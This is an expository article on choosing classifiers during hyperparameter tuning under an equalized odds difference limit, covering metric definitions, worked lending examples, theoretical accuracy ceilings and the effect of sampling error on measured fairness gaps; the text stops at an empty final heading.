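# Choosing machine learning models under an equalized odds limit: tight and loose fairness thresholds in hyperparameter tuning

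## Choosing a model under a limit on unequal error rates

A classifier is a computer program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones, for instance into loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will not. It can be right most of the time and still have unequal error rates, for example by refusing good applicants from one group more often than good applicants from another. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep one. They can apply a fairness rule when choosing, by keeping the most accurate version whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount.

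### Training, tuning and scoring

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and answer "yes" when the score is above a cut-off. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit past cases with known outcomes. Hyperparameters are settings that someone has to fix before training starts, such as how many decision trees to combine or how heavily to penalize complicated models. A configuration is one full choice of hyperparameters, and a trial consists of training and scoring one model with that configuration. *Sherpa* (2020), which describes a software library for tuning, gives a simple example in which the only hyperparameter is the number of hidden layers in a neural network, from one to four. The tuning algorithm proposes four layers, the user trains that network and records its accuracy, and the algorithm then proposes the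 next setting.

These choices can matter a good deal. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, describe an experiment on product reviews in which researchers tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The tuned model correctly labelled 91.56% of the reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.22% for the best neural network in the comparison. But each trial takes time. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized image classifier that takes more than two hours to train on a rented machine. A tuner therefore tries a limited number of configurations and has to choose among those.

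The tuner scores each trial on a validation set, a batch of cases kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training cases by memorizing them. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, treats tuning as black-box optimization, in which the tuner puts in a configuration and gets back only a validation loss. The simplest method, random search, tries configurations at random and keeps the one with the best validation result. That result overstates how well the chosen model performs, because the model was selected partly for how well it fit those particular cases. Franceschi and colleagues therefore call for a third batch, the test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

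Work in this field often uses two scores, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off. Google's course page *ROC and AUC* explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and coin-flipping has an AUC of 0.5.

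### Measuring the gap between groups

Write Y for the true outcome (1 for an applicant who repays, 0 for one who defaults), Ŷ for the model's answer (1 for "yes") and A for the applicant's group. Two rates describe how the model treats group a:

The true positive rate, TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the model's approval rate among people in group a who would repay.

The false positive rate for group a, FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the model's approval rate among people in that group who would default.

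*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires a model's prediction Ŷ to be independent of a person's group A given the true outcome Y. For yes-or-no predictions, this means every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Real models almost never meet that exactly, so practitioners measure the distance from it. The equalized odds difference, or EOD, is the larger of the two gaps:

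EOD = max( max TPR(a) − min TPR(a), max FPR(a) − min FPR(a) )

with each inner maximum and minimum running over all the groups. This is the default definition in Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing fairness, and it works for any number of groups. Chen, Saied and colleagues (2022), in *ACE*, a paper on stopping unpromising trials early, put false negative rates where Fairlearn has true positive rates. The two versions agree. Every applicant who would repay gets either a "yes" or a "no", so FNR = 1 − TPR in each group, and therefore

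|FNR(1) − FNR(2)| = |(1 − TPR(1)) − (1 − TPR(2))| = |TPR(1) − TPR(2)|.

By the same reasoning, *Equalized odds*, from the documentation of the R package yardstick, can use sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and get the same number.

Suppose a lender scores two groups, each with 100 people who would repay and 50 who would default. The model approves 90 repayers and 10 defaulters in the first group, and 75 repayers and 15 defaulters in the second. The true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.30, a gap of 0.10. The equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of the two gaps, 0.15.

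Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, asks only for equal true positive rates, so its difference here is 0.15 as well, and it would stay there however far apart the false positive rates drifted. Demographic parity difference compares the share of people approved whatever their true outcome, 100 of 150 against 90 of 150, and comes to about 0.07. That measure can look mild while EOD is extreme. A worked example in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* has eighteen people in three groups, with a demographic parity difference of 0.25 and an EOD of 1.0, the highest value possible. The model there says "yes" to both of the true negatives in one group and "no" to the only true negative in another. (It also shows how much a gap can rest on a handful of people.)

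The names of these measures are easy to confuse. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) uses EOD to mean equal opportunity difference, a looser measure than equalized odds difference. The AIF360 toolkit's "average odds difference" averages the two signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For the lender above it is (0.10 − 0.15)/2 = −0.025, which looks close to equality. The lender would meet a limit of 0.05 on the size of this average but not on equalized odds difference.

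All the measures that use Y also depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. If the records are skewed, for example by who got arrested or promoted, a model with an EOD of 0 agrees equally well with skewed records in every group. Fairlearn lists this as the main caveat to equalized odds.

### The selection problem

With a loss to minimize and a gap to limit, the choice of model becomes a constrained optimization problem. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, x is a configuration, ℓ(x) its validation loss, g(x) its measured gap and τ the fairness threshold:

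minimize ℓ(x) over all configurations x, subject to g(x) ≤ τ.

Here g is EOD. The loss may be one minus accuracy or one minus AUC. Chen and colleagues use AUC, which is a slightly odd match for EOD because only EOD depends on the cut-off. A configuration is feasible if it meets the limit, and the best feasible score is the best score among those configurations.

Choosing among ordinary models in this way can help only if their gaps differ. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, trained three kinds of model with random configurations to predict reoffending, and found very different levels of unfairness at the same accuracy. Among their random forests (classifiers that pool many decision trees), accepting an accuracy of 0.67 instead of 0.69 reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04.

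Five hypothetical trained models illustrate the rule. Model E predicts the most common outcome for everyone.

| Model | Accuracy | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.855 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.76 | 0 |

The winner depends on the threshold:

| Fairness threshold τ | Feasible models | Winner | Best feasible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | A, B, C, D, E | A | 0.86 |
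| 0.25 | B, C, D, E | B | 0.855 |
| 0.10 | D, E | D | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | D, E | D | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | E | E | 0.76 |

In the table, accuracy never falls as τ loosens, and this would be true for any pool of models. Let S(τ) be the set of models in the pool with EOD ≤ τ. If τ₁ < τ₂, every model that meets τ₁ also meets τ₂, so S(τ₁) is a subset of S(τ₂). The best score in S(τ₂) is therefore at least as high as the best score in S(τ₁).

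The argument holds only if the pool of models is fixed. A tuner that uses the threshold to choose which models to try next will train different models under different thresholds, and an unlucky search under a loose limit can return a worse model than a search under a tight one. The argument also applies only to gaps measured on the validation set. Because the pool contains only the models that were trained, it does not show how accurate the best possible classifier could be at a given τ.

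The models that meet a fairness limit are a subset of all models, so a limit cannot improve the best score. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) uses this nesting to explain why fairness limits tend to reduce accuracy, reasoning that the best model probably lies outside the subset. That is an extra assumption, which does not follow from the nesting. At τ = 0.325, the limit does not reduce the best accuracy here because the most accurate model already meets it.

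Moving the threshold can change which model is selected only when it crosses a model's EOD. In this pool, tightening it from 0.10 to 0.05 loses no accuracy, but loosening it from 0.10 to 0.11 admits model C and gains two points of accuracy. The steps are also uneven. Going from A to B lowers accuracy by half a point and EOD by 0.08, while going from D to E lowers accuracy by six points and EOD by only 0.04. Someone who tried only the five thresholds in the table would not learn that C was worth choosing. With a larger pool, accuracy still changes in steps, but there are more of them and they are smaller.

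If 76% of applicants repay, Model E approves everyone, so its true and false positive rates are both 1 in every group and its EOD is exactly 0. It is also useless, with an AUC of 0.5. Hardt and colleagues point out that constant predictors always satisfy equalized odds, and that the aim is to find a good predictor that does so. A perfect classifier also has an EOD of 0, so a very tight threshold forces poor accuracy only when no accurate model in the pool meets it. At τ = 0.01, Model E was the only model in the search that met the threshold.

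Some versions of this are less obvious. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that false positive rates can become equal because the better-off group's rate has risen, which usually does nothing for the worse-off group. EOD measures the size of a gap but not how it closed, so it makes sense to check each group's rates before accepting the top-ranked model.

### Two meanings of "hard constraint"

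Chen and colleagues tuned the same kind of model under EOD limits of 0.25 and 0.325, and labelled the first "hard" and the second "easy". A limit is hard when few of the models tried meet it, so the same limit can be hard for one pool of models and easy for another. The 0.25 limit was hard in their experiment, but four of the five invented models above meet it.

In the wider optimization literature, "hard" has another common meaning. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, found several uses of the word and followed the convention that a hard constraint forbids any violation, while a soft one allows violations but penalizes them in the objective. By that convention, both limits in the 2022 experiment, including the easy one, are hard constraints on the final model.

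Replacing the hard limit with a soft one can change which model is chosen. For the five models at τ = 0.10, suppose the soft rule subtracts from each model's accuracy a weight times the amount by which its EOD exceeds 0.10. With a weight of 1, model C scores 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.83 and beats D at 0.82, though C breaks the limit. With a weight of 0.1, B wins, though its EOD is more than twice the limit. The soft rule picks D, as the hard rule did, only when the weight exceeds 2.

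A tuner can also allow violations during the search and enforce the limit only on the final choice. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint relaxable if the computation still gives meaningful results when a trial violates it. A limit on EOD is relaxable because a model with an EOD of 0.30 still has a valid accuracy figure, and the tuner can use both numbers to choose where to search next. *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026) uses the term in this sense and lets infeasible points guide the search toward feasible ones.

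### Where fairness can enter

Model selection is one of four stages at which the gap in error rates can be reduced. The other three use bias mitigation methods, which Weerts and colleagues sort by stage. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by rebalancing the groups before training. Constrained learning builds a fairness requirement into what the algorithm optimizes during training. Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues did this by setting a separate cut-off for each group and, in some cases, making the decision partly at random.

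Perrone and colleagues argue for selection because each of the other approaches has practical drawbacks. Methods that alter training usually fit only one family of models. Adjusting outputs by group requires knowing each person's group when making a decision, which may be impossible or legally risky. Selection treats the training procedure as a black box, so it works with any kind of model. It needs group membership only for the validation cases, to compute the gap in error rates.

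Constrained search can be combined with mitigation methods, which have their own hyperparameters. Perrone and colleagues note that the same search can tune these too. In a similar system described in *FairAgent* (2025), the user chooses a mitigation method and states a fairness requirement, and the system searches the hyperparameters for the most accurate model that comes as close as possible to meeting it.

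## What theory says about the best accuracy at each threshold

A tuner can choose only among the models it has trained, whereas theorists ask how accurate any classifier could be with an equalized odds difference of at most τ. The answer depends on how well the available information separates people who will repay from those who will default, and on whether it separates them equally well in every group.

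### One ROC curve for each group

When a model scores applicants, a group's ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for that group as the cut-off falls from the highest score to the lowest. At first the model approves nobody, so both rates are 0. At the end it approves everyone, so both are 1. The curve is higher when the score ranks the group's members better.

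Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on this plot. As Hardt and colleagues point out, an ordinary cut-off always places a group on its own curve, so two groups can share a point only where their curves meet. The curves may meet only at the corners, where the model approves nobody or everybody.

A lender can reach points below a group's curve by choosing between cut-offs at random. If it applies one cut-off to a randomly chosen half of the group and another to the rest, the group's rates are midway between two points on the curve. By varying the cut-offs and the share of people who get each one, the lender can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve, or up to a straight line across any dip in the curve. Exact equalized odds allows any point that lies in this area for every group. The upper edge of the shared area follows whichever curve is lowest, so the group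 the model predicts least well limits the rates it can achieve for all groups.

Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each would repay, and the score is either high or low. Approving the high scorers gives group 1 a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and gives group 2 rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The EOD is 0.10. Under exact equality, the most accurate pair of rates that both groups can reach is group 2's. The lender can bring group 1 to those rates by deciding a random third of its cases by coin toss.

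| Fairness threshold τ | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Overall accuracy | Group 1 cases decided by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.10 or more | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | none |

### The problem as a linear program

A limit of τ lets the groups' points lie up to τ apart in each direction. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, turned the search for the best pair of points into a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Write D(s) for the area that group s can reach. For plain error rates the program is:

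minimize p₀ · FPR + p₁ · (1 − TPR)

subject to

- (FPR(s), TPR(s)) lies in D(s), for every group s
- |FPR(s) − FPR(t)| ≤ τ and |TPR(s) − TPR(t)| ≤ τ, for every pair of groups s and t

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people with Y = 0 and Y = 1. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the people with Y = 0. The overall TPR is the same kind of average, weighted by shares of the people with Y = 1. If one kind of error matters more than the other, its term gets a larger weight. The program is linear because the objective is a weighted sum and D(s), measured on a finite sample, is a polygon, which can be described by linear inequalities.

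In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, exact equality requires randomized decisions but a slack of 0.05 does not. In the table above, randomization is needed until the slack reaches 0.10. The slack needed to avoid randomization depends on how far apart the groups' ROC curves are.

Randomizing harms some applicants, because the model may accept a weaker candidate while rejecting a stronger one from the same group. *Cherry on the Cake* calls this cherry-picking and notes that exact equalized odds can force it when the groups' curves do not cross. At τ = 0 in the example, the model decides a third of group 1's applications at random, regardless of score.

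Ordinary tuning uses neither coin tosses nor separate cut-offs, so it can fall short of the theoretical best. In the previous section's five-model pool, the selected model at τ = 0.10 was D, with an accuracy of 0.82, because model C's EOD of 0.11 was just over the limit. If the lender instead sent each applicant at random to C or D, with a six-in-seven chance of C, expected accuracy would be 0.837 and the EOD would be at most (6 × 0.11 + 0.04)/7 = 0.10.

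### The best possible classifier

The best score to give the linear program is the true probability that a person will repay, given everything known about them, including their group. A classifier is Bayes-optimal if no other classifier using the same information does better. Hardt and colleagues proved that a Bayes-optimal classifier under equalized odds needs only this probability and the person's group.

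The proof modifies any classifier that meets the constraint. Before deciding on an applicant, the modified classifier replaces the applicant's details with those of a random person from the same group with the same probability of repaying. Among such people, the remaining details carry no information about who repays, so the swap changes neither the accuracy nor any group's error rates. The modified classifier therefore depends only on the applicant's group and probability of repaying.

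No lender knows the true probabilities, but a good estimate is nearly as useful. Suppose that, for every group, outcome and cut-off, the share of people scoring above the cut-off is within d of what it would be with the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues show that the best equalized odds classifier built from the estimate then has an expected loss at most 2√2 · d above the optimum. With d = 0.01, that is less than 0.03. (Cruz and Hardt's large experiment on census data fits this result.)

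For approximate limits, the optimal rule uses a separate cut-off for each group, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved for two groups. Their formula is easier to read as a matter of costs. Let s be +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and define

- cost of a false positive in group a: 1 + s · t₂ / P(A = a, Y = 0)
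- cost of a false negative in group a: 1 − s · t₁ / P(A = a, Y = 1)

The group's cut-off is the first cost divided by the sum of the two. The numbers t₁ and t₂ depend on τ and on the population. When the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, both are 0 and every cut-off is ½. If each combination of group and outcome makes up a quarter of the population and t₁ = t₂ = 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other. The formula assumes the probabilities vary continuously. With discrete features, many people can share the same probability, and the optimal rule may then have to randomize its predictions for those exactly at the cut-off.

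Zeng and colleagues also proved that for a single gap, such as the one in true positive rates, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the limit, so each further tightening lowers the best accuracy by at least as much as the last one of the same size. A mixing argument extends this to EOD, the larger of two gaps, which their proof does not cover. If we apply the best classifier at τ₁ to a random half of the population and the best classifier at τ₂ to the other half, the overall error is the average of their errors, and each gap is at most the average of τ₁ and τ₂. The best error at the midpoint is therefore no higher than the average of the two errors. A small pool of tuned models need not behave this way, as the uneven steps in the five-model pool showed.

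### Extensions and recent results

Many lenders cannot use group membership when deciding on an application. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derived the best classifier for that case. It starts with the answers of the most accurate unconstrained classifier and changes some of them. Each person has two "bias scores", one for each gap in equalized odds. A bias score measures how much changing that person's answer would affect the gap, relative to the model's confidence in the answer, since changing a confident answer loses more accuracy. The optimal rule depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, so only two numbers have to be fitted. This classifier is often the more appropriate comparison for a tuned model, which usually doesn't use group membership either. At the same fairness threshold, it can be no more accurate than the best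 classifier that uses group membership.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups and classes, again without using group membership at prediction. It limits how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate, whereas EOD measures how far the groups' rates are from each other. Two groups within ξ of the overall rate can be up to 2ξ apart, so setting ξ = 0.05 guarantees an EOD of at most 0.10, though it may exclude some classifiers that also meet that EOD limit.

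*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that, when people belong to several protected categories at once, the fairness-constrained problem has the same optimal value as an unconstrained problem with suitably weighted fairness terms. This result applies to optimization over all randomized classifiers but does not extend to choosing from a small pool of trained models, where using a weighted penalty can miss a model that would be chosen under a hard limit.

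All these formulas depend on probabilities that nobody observes directly. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the trade-off curve. A soft label is the probability c that a person's true outcome is positive. Without a fairness limit, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(c, 1 − c), so a person with c = 0.9 contributes 0.1. To add a limit, the method starts with a penalty on unfairness, works out each group's cut-off, estimates the resulting error and gap, and adjusts the penalty until the gap reaches the target. On Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict high incomes, the estimated errors were below those of all competing methods, even with noisy soft labels from a logistic regression.

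Sharma and colleagues cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds. Any classifier with an EOD of at most τ also has a true positive rate gap of at most τ, so the best accuracy under equal opportunity is an upper bound on the best accuracy under equalized odds at the same threshold. This bound may be loose.

Thresholds very close to zero can cause numerical problems. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, warn that replacing an exact equality with a small slack can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict. Very small slacks can also make the problem ill-conditioned, so that slight errors in the data change the solution a lot.

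### A ceiling for any classifier

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derived an upper limit on accuracy that can be calculated without finding the best classifier. Call the groups a and b. Let α be the share of people with Y = 1 and β the share in group a. Let d(a) be the total variation distance between the feature distributions of group a's positives and negatives. d(a) is the largest value of TPR(a) − FPR(a) that any classifier can achieve. It is 0 if the features are useless for predicting Y in that group and 1 if they separate the outcomes perfectly.

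The derivation starts from the definition of accuracy:

accuracy = α · TPR + (1 − α) · (1 − FPR).

The overall TPR is an average of the two groups' rates. Since TPR(a) can exceed TPR(b) by at most τ, the overall TPR is at most TPR(b) + ητ, where η is group a's share of the positives. In the same way, the overall FPR is at least FPR(b) − γτ, where γ is group a's share of the negatives. Substituting both gives

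accuracy ≤ (1 − α) + α · TPR(b) − (1 − α) · FPR(b) + (αη + (1 − α)γ)τ.

The last bracket is group a's share of everyone, β. If α is at most ½, replacing (1 − α) · FPR(b) with the smaller α · FPR(b) can only raise the right-hand side, which becomes (1 − α) + α · (TPR(b) − FPR(b)) + βτ. The difference TPR(b) − FPR(b) is at most d(b). A similar argument works when α is above ½, and swapping the groups gives a second limit. Together:

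accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(T₁, T₂), where

T₁ = min(α, 1 − α) · d(b) + βτ

T₂ = min(α, 1 − α) · d(a) + (1 − β)τ.

Without a fairness limit, the corresponding ceiling is max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) · d, where d is the distance for both groups pooled.

Zhong and Tandon estimated these quantities for three datasets. COMPAS covers 7,214 people and records whether they reoffended within two years. The estimates are α = 0.4425, β = 0.3418, d(a) = 0.3116, d(b) = 0.3359 and d = 0.5502, so

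T₁ = 0.1486 + 0.3418τ and T₂ = 0.1379 + 0.6582τ.

At τ = 0, the smaller term is T₂, and the ceiling is 0.5575 + 0.1379 = 0.695. At τ = 0.05, the smaller term is T₁, and the ceiling is 0.723. The two terms are equal at τ = 0.034. Loosening the threshold by 0.01 raises the ceiling by about 0.66 percentage points below that value and about 0.34 above it. The fairness limit stops lowering the ceiling at τ = 0.277, where T₁ reaches the unconstrained ceiling of 0.801.

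The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| Dataset | Ceiling at τ = 0 | Ceiling at τ = 0.05 | Unconstrained ceiling | Slope changes at τ = | Limit stops binding at τ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.034 | 0.277 |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.814 | 0.014 | 0.33 |
| Adult | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.017 | 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.10 would therefore lower the best possible accuracy on COMPAS and Law School but not on Adult. The 2022 experiment on hard and easy constraints used limits of 0.25 and 0.325. With the COMPAS figures, the best possible accuracies at those limits are 0.792 and 0.801, less than one percentage point apart.

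These ceilings may be impossible to reach. In the two-group example above, the formula gives 0.70 + 0.5τ up to τ = 0.10, which exactly matches the accuracies in the table. The formula is less accurate when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose 20% of people are positive, and the only feature is present in 60% of positives and 20% of negatives. The unconstrained formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. But negatives outnumber positives by 16 to 12 even among people with the feature, so the best classifier predicts negative for everyone and has an accuracy of 0.80.

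The distances are also estimates. Zhong and Tandon trained small neural networks to tell positives from negatives. If a network misses part of the difference, the estimated distance is too small and the true ceiling is higher than the reported one. Sampling error can push the estimate either way. Three classifiers they trained with fairness penalties stayed below the ceilings on all three datasets, which is reassuring but would not reveal a modest error.

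The estimates can be checked against each other. Write P₁ and P₀ for the distributions of features among positives and negatives, and add a or b for a single group. Then

P₁ − P₀ = γ(P₁ᵃ − P₀ᵃ) + (1 − γ)(P₁ᵇ − P₀ᵇ) + (η − γ)(P₁ᵃ − P₁ᵇ),

and therefore d ≤ max(d(a), d(b)) + |η − γ|. In words, the pooled distance can exceed the larger group distance by no more than the difference between group a's share of the positives and its share of the negatives.

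On COMPAS the excess is 0.5502 − 0.3359 = 0.214. For the three distances to be consistent, group a's share of the people who reoffended must differ from its share of those who did not by at least 21 percentage points. For example, group a could make up 22% of those who reoffended and 44% of those who did not, which would mean reoffending rates of 29% in group a and 52% in group b. Zhong and Tandon do not report these shares. If the real difference is smaller, at least one of the distances is wrong. Such an error would most affect 0.277, the threshold at which the limit stops binding, because that figure is proportional to the excess.

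### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness measures lead to "levelling down", in which the gap closes because some people are treated worse and nobody is treated better. This happens in the two-group example, where tightening τ from 0.10 to 0 lowers group 1's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 and leaves group 2's unchanged.

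Hardt and colleagues argue that if the worst-served group limits performance for everyone, a lender has a reason to collect better information about that group. This argument is convincing only if better information exists and the lender can get it. In the meantime, the coin toss still rejects some good applicants in group 1.

Levelling down is not always necessary. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which both groups have the same ROC curve but one group's scores are all shifted upward. A single cut-off then puts the groups at different points on the curve, and separate cut-offs can put them at the same point without randomization. The need for levelling down arises when one group's curve lies below the other's, because the features predict less well for that group.

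A lender can also rule out levelling down directly by adding a minimum true positive rate for each group to the program above as another linear constraint. In the example, if the lender wants exact equality without lowering anyone's true positive rate, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.53, and overall accuracy is 0.63 instead of 0.70. More of group 2's good applicants get loans, but so do many more people who will default.

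### Biased labels

Skewed records distort measured accuracy as well as EOD. *Cherry on the Cake* reports experiments in which researchers added bias to a dataset and found that fair models better predicted the original, unbiased labels. On this view, the trade-off comes partly from bad data. Zhong and Tandon summarize work by Dutta and colleagues, who proved that some distributions have no trade-off but also found trade-offs in real datasets.

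The objection weakens the case for treating lost accuracy as a real loss. But a tighter limit on EOD does not necessarily bring a model closer to the truth, because EOD is computed from the same labels. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, 60 of them qualified. The records are correct for group 1 but wrongly list 20 of group 2's qualified people as unqualified. A model that classifies everyone correctly has a recorded accuracy of 0.90. Its recorded false positive rate is 0 in group 1 and 20/60 in group 2, so its recorded EOD is 0.33, which exceeds even the easy limit of 0.325. A model that copies the records has a recorded accuracy of 1 and a recorded EOD of 0, but it rejects a third of group 2's qualified people.

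Fairness constraints might still help in such cases if they change what a model learns from noisy records. Cruz and Hardt cite work that found this effect under label noise. They left COMPAS out of their own experiments because its data has measurement bias and some of its features reveal the label. The ceilings above for COMPAS are therefore limits on how well a model can match its records, which may differ from how well the model can predict reoffending.

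## Whether a threshold met on validation data holds for new people

The examples so far treated each model's EOD as a known number, but a tuner can only estimate it from the people in the validation set. A lender wants the limit to hold for future applicants, and a model that meets it on the validation set may exceed it in use. The risk depends mainly on how few people were used to estimate the least certain error rate and on how many trials the tuner chose from.

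### The precision of a measured gap

With two groups, EOD is calculated from four rates, each measured on one cell of the data (the repayers or the defaulters in one group). If a cell has n people and the true rate is p, the measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). The squared standard error of the gap between two groups' rates is the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors.

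Suppose the validation set has 200 repayers in one group and 2,000 in the other, and the model's true positive rate is 0.7 in both. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/2000) = √(0.00105 + 0.000105) ≈ 0.034.

Nearly all of the standard error comes from the smaller group. Unlimited data on the larger group would lower it only to 0.032. Halving the standard error would require about 1,140 repayers in the smaller group.

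Sampling errors like these roughly follow a bell curve, which gives the chance that a model passes a check at each threshold. The column on both gaps is also based on 200 and 2,000 defaulters in the two groups, with a false positive rate of 0.3 in each. Repayers and defaulters are different people, so the errors in the two gaps are independent, and the chance of passing both checks is the product of the chances of passing each one.

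| Fairness threshold τ | Equal model passes on the true positive rate gap | Equal model passes on both gaps | Model with a true gap of 0.08 passes on that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 74% | 19% |
| 0.10 | over 99% | 99% | 72% |

At a threshold of 0.01, the full check rejects 19 out of 20 perfectly equal models. At 0.05, it rejects about a quarter of them, and the check on true positive rates passes about a fifth of the models whose real gap is 0.08. Some automated tuning experiments use these two thresholds. At 0.10, a model with a real gap of 0.08 meets the limit but is wrongly rejected in 28% of cases.

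Many real groups are smaller than this. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) compares sampling error in estimates of disparities with the bias that arises when analysts are unsure who belongs to which group. In simulated samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error was the larger problem in most scenarios. Groups such as American Indian and Alaska Native respondents often make up less than 1% of a sample, which is fewer than 100 people in a validation set of 10,000. Even with 100 people, half of them repayers, the standard error of that group's true positive rate alone would be about 0.065.

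### Why fair models look unfair

Sampling error also pushes measured gaps upward on average. When two groups have equal rates, the measured difference can fall on either side of zero, but EOD ignores the sign and counts both as unfairness. For the equal model above, the measured gap in true positive rates averages 0.027. Taking the larger of the two gaps raises the average to 0.038. The average also rises with the number of groups, because EOD compares the highest rate with the lowest. With five groups of 200 repayers each, all with a true rate of 0.7, the measured gap averages 0.075.

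Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common measures of disparity have this upward bias. In simulations, they also found it in the other measures they examined, including the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. They warn that developers may give up accuracy to remove a disparity that is mostly noise.

One measure, the variance of a rate across groups, can be corrected for sampling noise. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so an analyst can estimate that error term and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a larger correction. The usual bootstrap method draws new samples with replacement from the data and recalculates the measure each time, which adds sampling noise a second time, so the analyst has to subtract roughly twice as much. In simulations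 with 100 equally well-served groups, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, while the interval with the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time.

On the Adult census data, the ordinary intervals suggested clear differences in true positive rates across races and across age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have been unfair, because the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set, too few people to rule out a substantial gap. The correction also applies to a variance, so it does not directly produce a corrected EOD to use in tuning.

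### Why the selected model can be worse than it looks

Selection biases the result in the opposite direction. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the pool contains ten models with a true gap of 0.08, all more accurate than any fairer model. Each has a 19% chance of passing. If the errors in their measured gaps were independent, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%, and the tuner would then select one that passed. The models that pass have an average measured gap of about 0.03, less than half the true one.

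The models' sampling errors are correlated because the tuner scores every trial on the same people. If the 200 repayers in the smaller group happen to be easy cases, almost every model's true positive rate for that group will come out too high. Two models that each approve 70% of repayers and disagree on 10% of them have sampling errors with a correlation of 0.76. Ten identical models would all pass or all fail, with a 19% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten similar models passes lies between 19% and the 88% expected if their errors were independent. Similarity makes it less likely that any model passes by luck, but it also makes a long list of passing trials weak evidence that the limit is achievable, since one favourable sample can let them all through. A tuner that uses earlier scores to choose later configurations links the trials further, because it searches near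 models that scored well partly by luck.

Performance scores show the same kind of selection effect. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs. They used separate test data to compare each run's final choice, the model with the best validation score, with the models that had held the best validation score earlier in the run. They left out runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score at any point. In about 60% of the remaining runs, none of the earlier models did better than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test data than the first configuration tried.

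In a closer look at 14,400 random-search runs, the odds of this problem rose with the number of trials and then levelled off. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. Repeated cross-validation, which splits the data into parts several times and uses each part in turn for validation, also lowered the odds, but by less. Schneider and colleagues studied accuracy, AUC and similar scores, not fairness gaps. A fairness gap usually depends on far fewer people than overall accuracy does, so the problem is probably worse for EOD.

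### Tuning to a stricter threshold

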